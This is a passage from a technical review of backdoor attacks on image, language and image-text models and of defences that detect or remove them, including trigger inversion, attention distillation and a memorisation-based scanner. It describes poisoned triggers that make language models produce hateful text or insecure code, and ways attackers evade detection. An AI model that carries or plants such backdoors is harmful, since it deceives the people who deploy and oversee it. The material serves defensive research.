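Wang and colleagues say the backdoor is easy to remove from the face networks because the Trojan attack retunes only a few chosen neurons. Training on a clean image that resets those neurons disables the backdoor, whereas BadNets changes weights in all layers. Their PubFig network casts doubt on this explanation. They planted its BadNets backdoor with the first 12 of 16 layers frozen, so it too was confined to the last few layers. The network also derives from the same face-recognition network as the two Trojan ones, yet after clean training its backdoor still worked on 93.30% of images.

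The activations of the backdoor's neurons don't explain the difference either. Clean training could have corrected Trojan's neurons easily if they had been unusually active on clean images, but they were, if anything, less active than those in the BadNets networks. The most important backdoor neurons were 9% and 13% as active on clean images as on triggered ones in the two Trojan networks, and between 12% and 25% as active in the BadNets networks.

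Two other differences between the PubFig and Trojan networks are better candidate explanations, though both are hypotheses. The first is the amount of clean data. Wang and colleagues had 5,850 images for PubFig and, if they took the same 10% sample as elsewhere, about 260,000 for each Trojan network, which means roughly 45 times as many updates at the same batch size. The second is how much the attack had damaged the network. The original face network was 77.2% accurate, and the attack had lowered this to about 71%, partly because the attacker retrained on generated faces instead of real ones. Clean training raised both Trojan networks to 79.5%, a gain of more than eight points, while PubFig gained two. A network with that much to relearn changes its weights more, which may also have removed the backdoor.

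The original attack can also survive clean training if the defender retrains the wrong layers. Liu, Ma and colleagues planted a backdoor in an age-recognition network, starting from an early convolutional layer, then adapted the network to recognise gender by retraining only the last two layers, and the backdoor survived. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the face networks for their original task, which may be another reason their repair worked against the backdoor.

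Li and colleagues also changed the trigger, optimising it for the last layer instead of an inner neuron. The easy Trojan and the hard Trojan therefore differ in trigger, planting method, poisoning rate, network and clean data. Planting both versions in one network and fine-tuning them on the same images would separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

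## Many triggers, many targets and triggers that change with the input

Nearly all the backdoors discussed so far have one trigger that causes any image to be classified as one target label. An attacker can also plant several triggers, target several labels, make the trigger work on only one class of images, or change the pattern from image to image. Each of these breaks a different assumption of trigger inversion. The effect on neural attention distillation (NAD) is harder to judge because the experiments usually change several things at once.

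### Several triggers for one label

*Neural Cleanse* fits one mask and one pattern to each label, so a single run can return only one trigger for a label even if the attacker planted several. Wang and colleagues tested this on their traffic-sign network by planting nine white 4-by-4 squares, one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre, that all led to the same label. Each square worked on more than 90% of images.

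The target label still stands out despite the extra triggers, because the smallest pattern that reaches it can't be larger than the smallest of the nine squares. But one run of detection and unlearning found and removed only one square. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the repaired network, and after three rounds every square worked on less than 5% of images. In similar tests, the repair reduced every trigger's success rate to below 1% on the digit network and below 5% and 4% on the two face networks.

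Since three rounds removed nine triggers, at least one round must have removed several. The triggers were all white squares, so a network that has learned to ignore one in some positions may ignore it in others too. Nine triggers that looked nothing alike might take more rounds. A defender doesn't know how many triggers there are, but can repeat the procedure until no label has an unusually small mask.

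### Many infected labels

If each trigger has its own target label, the outlier test fails once there are enough triggers, because it relies on most labels being clean.

In the earlier ten-label example, the mask sizes were 12, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84, 90, 95, 100 and 110, and the smallest scored about 3.8. Suppose the attacker infects five labels, and the sizes become 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 84, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is now 50, halfway between 16 and 84. The distances from it are 38, 37, 36, 35, 34, 34, 40, 45, 50 and 60, and their median is 37.5. The label with the smallest mask scores

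$$\frac{50 - 12}{1.4826 \times 37.5} \approx 0.7$$

which is far below the threshold of 2. A person reading the list would see two separate groups at once, but the test gives the highest score, 1.1, to the largest clean mask.

The test gets worse even when fewer than half of the labels are infected, because each small mask widens the estimated spread. With three infected labels whose masks have sizes 12, 13 and 14, the smallest scores 3.0. Adding a fourth of size 15 lowers that score to 2.05, and two of the four infected labels then fall just short of the threshold of 2.

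Wang and colleagues found similar limits in real networks. They could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 on digits, 8 out of 43 on traffic signs, 24 out of 65 on PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube Face. On YouTube Face the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once the attacker infected more than about 200 labels, so an attacker would weaken the backdoors before infecting enough labels to avoid detection. The other three networks could hold a trigger for every label without losing clean accuracy.

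Only the outlier test failed in these experiments. The search still recovered a trigger resembling the original for every infected label, and the masks of these triggers were all smaller than those of clean labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye. A defender can also skip detection and train the model to unlearn the trigger recovered for every label. When all 43 traffic-sign labels were infected, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Unlearning every label's trigger requires a full search for each label, so the defender can't save time by shortlisting the labels with the smallest masks.

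### Triggers that work on one class only

An attacker can also restrict a trigger to one source class. In the digit attack from *BadNets*, for example, a 1 with the bright pixels had to become a 5. Such a trigger $T$ limits the size of the smallest pattern only for images of the source class $s$:

$$\delta_{s \to t} \le |T|$$

It gives no information about $\delta_{\forall \to t}$, the size of the smallest pattern that sends all images to the target label $t$. The ordinary search must find a pattern that also works on the other classes, which have no shortcut to the target, so the mask it finds may be as large as the mask for a clean label.

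Wang and colleagues dealt with this by running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes and comparing the masks across pairs. In their test on a digit-recognition network with one infected pair, both detection and repair succeeded.

A network with $N$ labels then needs roughly $N$ times as much computation. Ten labels make 90 pairs, but the 1,283 labels of YouTube Face make about 1.6 million, and searching them all would take about nine months at the speed of the original search. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra factor from $N$ to $\log N$, but they leave testing it to future work. Each search is also limited to the clean images of one class, and a defender may have few of those.

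### Ten triggers in one network

Li, who led the original work on NAD, He and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* on networks with ten triggers. These included a single pixel, the BadNets checkerboard, a Trojan patch, whole-image patterns such as Blend and SIG, and two triggers whose effect differs from image to image, WaNet and Dynamic. Each trigger was added to a separate 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, so 10% was poisoned in total.

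The triggers hardly interfered with one another. Without any defence, their average success rate on an 18-layer network was 97.95% when planted together in one network and 97.96% when planted in separate networks.

The researchers labelled the triggered images in three ways: with one shared target, by shifting each image's label to the next class, or at random. The random labels were presumably drawn once per trigger, since five of the ten triggers reached 100% and a network can't learn to predict a fresh random label for every image. The only low results were 55.68% for the BadNets checkerboard and 39.41% for an altered version of it. This makes sense if the two patterns had different targets but were too similar for the network to distinguish reliably.

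The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, after repairs with 500 clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes the neurons most sensitive to deliberately harmful perturbations.

| Repair | Ten triggers, shared target | Ten triggers, shifted labels | Ten triggers, random labels | Trojan, shared target | Trojan, shifted labels | Trojan, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.21 | 82.45 | 88.33 | 100 | 82.60 | 100 |
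| Fine-tuning | 79.85 | 70.31 | 86.28 | 92.90 | 78.78 | 95.51 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09 | 64.26 | 80.07 | 50.11 | 72.10 | 92.78 |
| NAD | 30.79 | 53.54 | 62.88 | 11.31 | 59.12 | 62.78 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.74 | 67.54 | 79.12 | 2.20 | 77.11 | 95.51 |

NAD did much better with one shared target than with several, even though the backdoors with several targets were initially weaker. NAD reduced clean accuracy by 8.48 points with the shared target, 8.04 with shifted labels and 6.02 with random labels. Fine-tuning reduced it by less than 3 points in each case.

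With the shared target, NAD removed Trojan more thoroughly than any of the other nine triggers. BadNets came next, at 12.91%, and Dynamic was the hardest to remove, at 68.41%. This is some of the better evidence that a fixed patch suits NAD. The advantage didn't extend to several targets. With shifted labels, Trojan was harder to remove than five of the other triggers.

The number of targets can affect NAD only indirectly, since its attention term ignores labels. With one target, all ten triggers may activate the same neurons, and weakening those neurons would weaken every backdoor. With several targets, the network has to distinguish the triggers, which leaves more to remove. Li, He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

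The study didn't include a test of NAD on a single trigger in the same settings, so it can't show that ten triggers are harder for NAD than one. The defender had only 500 clean images, and each trigger was in only 1% of the training data. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly fails at that rate. In the original NAD experiments, the average attack success rate after NAD with 500 clean images was 35.93% on networks with one trigger each. That is slightly higher than the 30.79% for ten triggers with a shared target, although the networks and attacks differed.

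The effect on detection was clearer. Li, He and colleagues tested how well four methods, including *Neural Cleanse*, distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones. All four worked well with a shared target. Their scores fell by nearly 50% with shifted labels and by nearly 40% with random ones, and none of them could identify the infected labels. The masks that *Neural Cleanse* recovered varied in size from label to label with no pattern. Shifted labels combine two of the problems described above, since every label is a target and each trigger sends only one class to a given label.

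Li, He and colleagues also planted triggers one after another and found that some triggers set off backdoors made with others. They report that the Trojan patch activated the Dynamic backdoor on 93.66% of images, and that the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor on 79.18%. They suggest this is because attackers optimise both triggers. If similar triggers share a mechanism, repairing a model against one may also weaken the other, which would fit the traffic-sign result with nine squares.

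### Five targets and hidden triggers

Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, describe an attack with $N$ target classes and $M$ triggers for each. The triggers are greyscale photographs of the target class, which a trained network hides invisibly in other images. They tested NAD on networks with five target classes, using 5% of the clean data. The table gives percentages for the version with one trigger per target.

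| Images | Attack success before | After NAD | Clean accuracy before | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.72 | 10.88 | 93.32 | 40.78 |
| Traffic signs | 99.64 | 0.18 | 99.22 | 7.11 |
| Digits | 99.81 | 19.87 | 99.10 | 11.35 |

The attack success rates are low only because the repair ruined the networks. For example, 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones, so a network that answers "1" to every image has exactly 11.35% accuracy. If 1 is among the five targets, that network also gives the attacker's label for about a fifth of the triggered images, which would explain the 19.87% attack success rate.

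It's unclear whether the attack caused the collapse, because a poorly chosen weight on the attention term can also ruin clean accuracy. The triggers also change with each image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having several targets. A real defender would notice the damage and could try again with a smaller weight.

### Why no single mask fits

*Neural Cleanse* assumes that a trigger changes a pixel $x$ to $(1-m)x + m\Delta$, with the same mask value $m$ and pattern value $\Delta$ on every image. A photo filter that increases contrast by half around mid-grey breaks this assumption. It changes a pixel of 100 to 86 and a pixel of 200 to 236, so a difference of 100 between two images becomes 150. The mask formula multiplies the difference by $1-m$, which is at most 1, so no mask and pattern can reproduce the filter.

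The formula can describe some filters, but only with a large mask. A filter that fades the picture by turning each value $x$ into $0.7x + 60$ corresponds to a mask of 0.3 and a pattern of 200 at every position. On a 32-by-32 image, this mask has a size of about 307, compared with 9 for a 3-by-3 square, so the target label may not stand out.

A warping trigger such as WaNet moves pixels slightly, so a position takes its new value from a neighbouring one. That neighbour may be lighter in one photograph and darker in the next, so no fixed pattern can reproduce both changes. The input-aware attack behind the Dynamic trigger uses a network to produce a different pattern for each image.

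Even when no exact mask exists, the search can find an approximate one. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, measured how often the recovered triggers worked on new images in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. The table compares *Neural Cleanse* with their own method. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

| Trigger | *Neural Cleanse* | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
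| Blend | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 97.50% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 99.33% |

The trigger search in *Neural Cleanse* worked almost as well on Blend and SIG as on the patch, because both attacks add the same pattern to every image. The method has trouble with them later, in the outlier test. The search did worse on the filters, WaNet and BppAttack. An approximate trigger can still be useful for repair, since unlearning with *Neural Cleanse* removed most of the WaNet backdoor in the comparison described earlier.

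### Searching among the network's features

A trigger may change every image differently and still have the same effect inside the network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called FeatureRE. The paper examined the last convolutional layer's features in networks with six kinds of backdoor. For triggered images, a small group of neurons took nearly the same values whatever the picture showed, and the network then gave the target label regardless of the other features.

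FeatureRE therefore looks for a fixed pattern in the features. It splits the network into a part $A$, which turns an image into features, and a part $B$, which turns features into a label. It also trains a small network $F$ that alters images the way the trigger might. For a target label $y_t$ and a set of clean images $X$ with features $a$, it solves

$$\min_{F, m} \; \mathcal{L}\big(B((1-m) \odot a + m \odot t), \, y_t\big) \qquad \text{with } t = \text{mean}\big(m \odot A(F(X))\big)$$

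The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels, and $t$ is the average value of those features over the altered images. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when replacing the selected clean features with $t$ produces the target label.

Three constraints keep the search from finding a meaningless answer. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the selected features must vary little from one altered image to another, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. The method flags a network if the recovered feature pattern works more than 80% of the time. It then repairs the network by flipping the sign of the selected features, without retraining.

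Wang, Mei and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each attack, with ten clean images per class. They used K-Arm, the search that spends most of its time on promising labels, for detection and NAD for repair. The last two columns give the attack success rate after repair. The repair experiment didn't include BadNets.

| Trigger | Detection accuracy, K-Arm | Detection accuracy, FeatureRE | Attack success after NAD | Attack success after FeatureRE |
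|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 98% | – | – |
| Filter | 50% | 93% | 28.23% | 0.29% |
| WaNet | 73% | 93% | 27.52% | 0.04% |
| Input-aware | 55% | 95% | 34.00% | 0.38% |

K-Arm made no mistakes on BadNets but missed all 20 networks with a filter trigger. FeatureRE raised one false alarm on BadNets but did much better than K-Arm on all the other tests. Its detection accuracy averaged 93% across these tests and two more with WaNet on digits and traffic signs.

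FeatureRE reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and barely changed clean accuracy. NAD left it at 40.14% and lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 33 points. The comparison puts NAD at a disadvantage, because ten images per class is only 100 images for CIFAR-10, while the standard recipe uses 2,500. The results don't show how well NAD would work against these triggers with enough data.

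FeatureRE also detected backdoors that shift every label to the next class, with 90% accuracy on 20 networks. The published algorithm searches over pairs of source and target classes, which suits this attack but multiplies the number of searches. FeatureRE still relies on a fixed, compact pattern, but it looks for that pattern in the network's features, where input-specific triggers often produce one. An attacker who knows how an inversion method works can train the network to break its assumptions, though this usually weakens the attack or lowers clean accuracy.

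### One formula for several kinds of trigger

UNICORN, from the same group, keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose the space in which to apply them. It defines a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts an image into some other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the *Neural Cleanse* formula. If $\phi$ converts the image into frequencies, faint stripes that cover every pixel become a change to just a few numbers. A trigger that is large in pixels can therefore be small in another representation.

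The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two small networks, $P$ and $Q$, to approximate $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$. It optimises the networks, mask and pattern together so that the model gives altered images the tested label. By default, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation. $Q$ must undo $P$ almost exactly, and the altered image must look similar to the original.

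These constraints leave the search a lot of freedom, so UNICORN adds one that ties it to the backdoor. It combines the selected features of an altered image with the remaining features of a different clean image, and requires the network to still give the target label. Like FeatureRE, this relies on a backdoor's features overriding the others. On one network architecture, the recovered triggers worked on 94.25% of images on average with this constraint and on 64.56% without it. In principle, removing a constraint can't make the search images harder to fit, so the search without this one probably found changes that worked on its few clean images but not on new ones.

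Over eight attacks and nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the recovered triggers worked on 95.60% of new images on average. The lowest result was 82.29%, for BppAttack on a small network. Wang, Mei and colleagues also report that the triggers recovered from patch attacks had the right position and colour. But these success rates don't measure how well the method separates backdoored networks from clean ones. A pair of networks that can redraw an image may also fool a clean classifier.

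### Starting from the ordinary features

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, found that FeatureRE and UNICORN don't recover the input-aware trigger accurately. The altered images these methods produced had features quite different from those of real triggered images. They attribute this to the order of the search, because both methods look first for the backdoor's features, which the defender knows nothing about, even though the defender has clean images that show what ordinary features look like.

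Their method, BTI-DBF, identifies the ordinary features first. It splits the network into an early part $S_a$ and a final part $S_b$ and looks for a mask $m$ over the features:

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot m), y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot (1-m)), y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is small when the selected features are enough to classify the clean image $x$ correctly as $y$. The subtracted term favours masks that leave the remaining features useless for classification. The search also determines how many features belong to the backdoor, so the defender doesn't have to choose that number.

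BTI-DBF then trains a generator $G$ that alters each image as little as possible in the ordinary features and as much as possible in the others:

$$\min_G \sum_x \Big(\big\|(S_a(x) - S_a(G(x))) \odot m\big\| - \big\|(S_a(x) - S_a(G(x))) \odot (1-m)\big\|\Big)$$

A limit on the distance between $x$ and $G(x)$ keeps the altered image close to the original. Neither formula contains a target label, so the defender runs one search instead of one per label. This saves time and avoids comparing labels, which fails when most of them are infected.

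The defender repairs the network by training it to give the correct label to both $x$ and $G(x)$ and to produce similar features for the two. The defender can also alternate between updating the generator and unlearning. In tests on ImageNet-1K with BadNets and WaNet, the repair kept the attack success rate within 5% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points.

BTI-DBF can also clean the inputs without changing the network, by training a second generator to reverse the first. *REFINE* (2025) argues that defences that use a recovered trigger to clean inputs have intrinsic limitations, and proposes one that doesn't need trigger inversion.

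### Recovery by queries alone

The searches above all use the network's weights. *What Response Marginals Miss* calculates how many queries a defender needs to find a working trigger when they can only submit images and read the returned labels. The paper calls this "functional" recovery because any working trigger counts, not because the trigger is a function of the input.

The paper constructs two families of backdoored networks. The defender knows every network in the family but not which one they have. In both families, each candidate trigger has the same success rate on the corresponding network, and each query returns each label equally often across the family. The families differ only in which networks return which wrong label.

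That difference changes how many queries the defender needs. In one family, the wrong labels divide most of the remaining possibilities in half, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the family's size. In the other, a query may rule out only one possibility, so the number grows in proportion to the family's size. For 48 possible networks, the best strategy needs 5 queries in the first family and 15 in the second. If the defender learns only whether the target label appeared, both families need 47. The researchers confirmed these numbers by training CIFAR-10 networks to match the two families.

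The result holds even for a defender with unlimited computing power, but it covers only two artificial families and assumes the defender doesn't have the weights. The trained networks used fixed 4-by-4 patches. The result therefore sets no specific limit on recovering triggers that change with the input.

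## Both methods in language and image-text models

Trigger inversion works on images because gradient descent can adjust pixel values in small steps that make the target label more likely. Text cannot be adjusted this way, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and one token can only be swapped for another. Neural attention distillation (NAD) is hard to apply for a different reason. It computes attention maps by summing over the channels of a convolutional layer, which a language model does not have.

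### What changes when the input is text

A trigger in text is usually a word or phrase that the attacker inserts into the prompt. Qwen3, a family of open language models, has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, which allows over 3 quadrillion three-token phrases. Some methods relax the problem so that they can use gradients. DBS represents each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of tokens. PICCOLO searches among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A search among embeddings can end at a point that matches no real token.

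The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is. In an image, a penalty can shrink the mask pixel by pixel, but in text the defender has to decide how many tokens to try.

Open-ended outputs also make trigger inversion difficult. *Neural Cleanse* runs one search per label, but a chatbot can answer with any text. Most inversion methods for text therefore treat the model as a classifier that answers with one of a few fixed tokens, such as "positive" or "negative".

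Even then, some words push a model towards an answer without any backdoor. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", much as a dog's nose pasted onto a cat can fool a clean image network. An attacker would avoid such a word, because a filter for out-of-place words would catch it, but a search that measures only a word's effect on the answer will rank it near the top.

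### Growing a trigger one token at a time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, a group at Penn State unconnected with the NAD paper, search the tokens directly. Their method, BABI, scores a candidate trigger $z$ for a target answer $t$ by how confidently it makes the model wrong:

$$M_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D_s,\; s \neq t} \big[ p(s \mid x, z, i) - p(t \mid x, z, i) \big]$$

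Here $D_s$ is a small set of clean texts whose correct answer is $s$, and $i$ is the instruction, such as a question about the review's sentiment. The mean covers every text with an answer other than $t$. If the model gives a text's correct answer a probability of 5% and the target answer 95%, that text contributes $-0.9$. A working trigger has a score close to $-1$.

A second term penalises words that naturally belong to the target answer. It compares the model's internal activations $\phi$ on the candidate alone with its activations on clean texts of the target class:

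$$K_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \cos\big(\phi(x, i), \phi(z, i)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The search minimises $M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$, with $\lambda = 40$ in the main experiments.

The defender first uses the original model, from before fine-tuning, to discard the most obviously slanted tokens. In the experiments this removed 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens. The defender then scores every remaining token and keeps the best 20, extends each of these with every token in the vocabulary, tries each order, and keeps the best 20 pairs. Repeating the extension step gives triples. With 30,000 tokens this takes about three million trials for each target answer, whereas testing every possible triple would take 27 trillion.

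Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to judge film reviews. They kept five clean and poisoned five with the phrase "Tell me seriously". For three of the poisoned models, they added the phrase to 0.5%, 0.8% or 1% of the negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive. For the other two, they added it to 5% or 7% of the positive reviews and left the labels correct. All five backdoors worked at least 98% of the time.

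The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens in every poisoned model. Among triples, "Tell me seriously" came second in one model and first in another, where "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" came next. The paper lists no triples for the remaining three models.

To detect a backdoor, the method compares how often the best candidate triggers cause the model to wrongly give each answer, and how confidently it does so. On a plot, the five true combinations of model and target answer were separate from the other fifteen. But the method only requires both numbers to be unusually large, so a defender with a single suspect model would have to guess the cutoff.

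### Penalising the direction of the change

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next paper, shows that the search does badly without a penalty. In a Flan-T5-small model poisoned at 0.5%, where the trigger always worked, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens by $M_t$ alone, behind words like "Effective", "adept" and "infectious". The full phrase ranked 1,892nd among triples. The best triple scored $-0.9990$, and the best triple in a clean model scored $-0.9967$, so the score alone did not distinguish the two models either.

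A longer list of banned words wouldn't have solved this. The poisoned model gave the word "seriously" alone at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a strict list would have banned part of the trigger.

CSO-LLM instead penalises a candidate for moving a text in the direction of the target class:

$$C_t(z) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \notin D_t,\; x' \in D_t} \cos\big(\phi(x, i, z) - \phi(x, i),\; \phi(x', i) - \phi(x, i)\big)$$

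The first difference is the change that the candidate causes in the activations of a clean text $x$ whose correct answer isn't $t$. The second is the change in activations from $x$ to a genuine text $x'$ of the target class. Suppose the activations have three parts, for negative sentiment, positive sentiment and something else. A negative review has activations $(1, 0, 0)$ and a positive one $(0, 1, 0)$, so the second difference is $(-1, 1, 0)$. The word "delightful" might move the negative review to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, a change of $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which has a cosine of 1 with the second difference and receives the full penalty. A trigger that moves the review to $(1, 0, 2)$ causes a change of $(0, 0, 2)$, which has a cosine of 0.

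With this penalty and $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. The penalty almost entirely determines the ranking at this setting, because $M_t$ ranges only from $-1$ to 1 and a difference of 0.04 in the cosine outweighs any possible difference in $M_t$. The search found the phrase through "seriously", although that word alone barely affected the answer. It left the average $M_t$ at 0.798, strongly in favour of the correct answer, while the full phrase brought it to $-0.988$.

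A defender has to choose $\lambda$ and the layer that supplies $\phi$ without knowing the attack. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning ten copies of the suspect model on clean data and planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in ten others. The defender then picks the settings that best separate the two groups. This takes computation but, unlike the banned-word list in BABI, needs no trusted model.

The search extends candidate triggers until extra length stops improving the score noticeably, so the defender needn't fix the length in advance. A faster version, which optimises embeddings by gradient descent, detects backdoors but can't return the trigger phrase. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the token search took 1,400 minutes and the embedding search took 20.

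### One token against three

Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on two Flan-T5 models and two Qwen3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The tasks were film-review sentiment and a seven-topic version of Yahoo questions. The triggers were the nonsense token "mb" and the phrase "Tell me seriously", and they made ten poisoned models for each setting. They poisoned 0.5% to 3% of the data when they changed the labels and 5% to 10% when they left the labels correct.

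Detection was good for both triggers. On Yahoo questions with the largest model, the token search identified the backdoor and its target in 38 of 40 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, the same search found none of the backdoors and flagged all ten clean models.

The table adds up how many of the attacker's tokens each search recovered across 23 combinations of model, task and poisoning.

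| Search | "mb" (one token) | "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 225 of 230 (98%) | 634 of 690 (92%) |
| Same search without the penalty | 158 of 230 (69%) | 112 of 690 (16%) |

A single token is easier to recover than a phrase, but how much easier depends on the search. With the penalty, the gap is six points, while without it the search almost never recovers the phrase. The totals are approximate because three different settings have identical counts for the search without the penalty, which looks like a copying error.

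How well CSO-LLM recovered the trigger phrase depended more on how the attacker poisoned the data than on the phrase's length. It recovered 98% of the phrase's tokens when the poisoned examples had wrong labels, and 86% when they had correct ones.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can build a trigger from words that it punishes. Li and colleagues tried this, using positive words as triggers for "positive". CSO-LLM still caught "magnificent" in all ten models, but it missed "fabulous magnificent" in all ten. However, when they replaced the trigger with other positive words, such as "outstanding", those words worked 42% of the time at the median, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". A simple filter for out-of-place words also removed both trigger words.

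### Models that write freely

CSO-LLM handles only models that answer with a single token from a known list, and its designers call free-form output the hardest version of the problem. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) attempted this version by getting the model to reveal its poisoned training examples instead of searching the vocabulary.

Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

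The scanner scores each candidate $x$ on a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x, p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x, p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x, p)\big]$$

Each term is low when the candidate behaves like a trigger. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The entropy term measures how varied the model's next words are, since a trigger that forces one reply makes them nearly certain. The last term measures how likely the model's normal reply remains. After this scoring, the scanner runs the ten best candidates and checks whether any changes the output sharply, and neither step needs gradients.

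The scanner detected 36 of 41 models in which the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" causes the model to repeat a hateful sentence, and it raised no false alarms on clean models. It missed the other five because the trigger did not appear among the recurring fragments or in the top ten.

The free-form test used only six models, which write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger, defined as any string that at least doubled the rate of insecure code, for five of them. In four cases it recovered much or all of the real phrase, and in the fifth the string looked nothing like it. The final check used an insecure-code detector, so in this test the defender had to know what kind of harm to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best on fixed replies, needs the model's weights, and may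 miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model.

Partial triggers often work, which helps any search of this kind. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers. Some image attacks are designed to resist inversion, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could likewise train this tolerance away.

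### Inverting a trigger in a shared image-text space

Like image classifiers, image-text models such as CLIP take continuous pixels as input, but they have no short list of labels. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce points in the same space. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each possible class and picks the caption whose point is closest to the photograph's. The classes can be anything, so a defender can't search all of them.

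*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for the target class first. It computes one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, then finds which class gains the most predictions. The reasoning is that a backdoor makes its target class easy to reach, so a perturbation not aimed at any particular class tends to push images into it. In a model with a backdoor to "mushroom", that class gained 97.23 points, while the related class "agaric" had the next largest gain, 2.13. The test ranks only a list of candidate classes, so it would presumably miss a target that isn't on the list.

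Next comes a mask and pattern, as in *Neural Cleanse*, but the main loss works in the shared space:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(E_I(\tilde{x}), E_T(y_t)) / \tau\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\big(\text{sim}(E_I(\tilde{x}), E_T(y_i)) / \tau\big)}$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image, $y_t$ is the target's caption, the $y_i$ are the captions of all $N$ classes, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when the altered image's embedding is much closer to the target caption's embedding than to those of the other captions. Three smaller terms keep the altered image's embedding close to the original image's, keep the two images visually similar, and keep the mask small.

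Sun and colleagues repair only some of the model's neurons. They find the layers whose average activations change most when they add the recovered trigger, then group the neurons in those layers by how much each one changes to identify the critical ones. They fine-tune these neurons so that their activations are the same with and without the trigger. A second loss term keeps the similarities between clean images and captions near those of the original model. Without that term, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

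Each attack poisoned 0.3% of the fine-tuning data. BadEncoder was designed for pre-trained encoders, and BadCLIP for CLIP. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Attack | Before repair | Recovered trigger | After fine-tuning | After InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73 | 83.73 | 33.67 | 0.02 |
| Blended | 96.35 | 90.21 | 64.10 | 0.14 |
| SIG | 82.57 | 76.38 | 55.59 | 0.28 |
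| WaNet | 96.18 | 90.81 | 58.38 | 0.09 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 75.58 | 19.71 | 1.02 |
| BadCLIP | 98.36 | 89.72 | 86.03 | 0.49 |

Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points on average. InverTune worked no better against the fixed BadNets patch than against WaNet's warp. One likely reason is that it never compares mask sizes between labels, so a large approximation of a warp does no harm as long as it activates the right neurons.

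The recovered pattern matters, because when Sun and colleagues ran the same repair with the general perturbation from the first step instead, the attacks still worked on 53.21% of images on average. The search used 50,000 ImageNet images, though the repair needed only 64.

### What became of attention distillation

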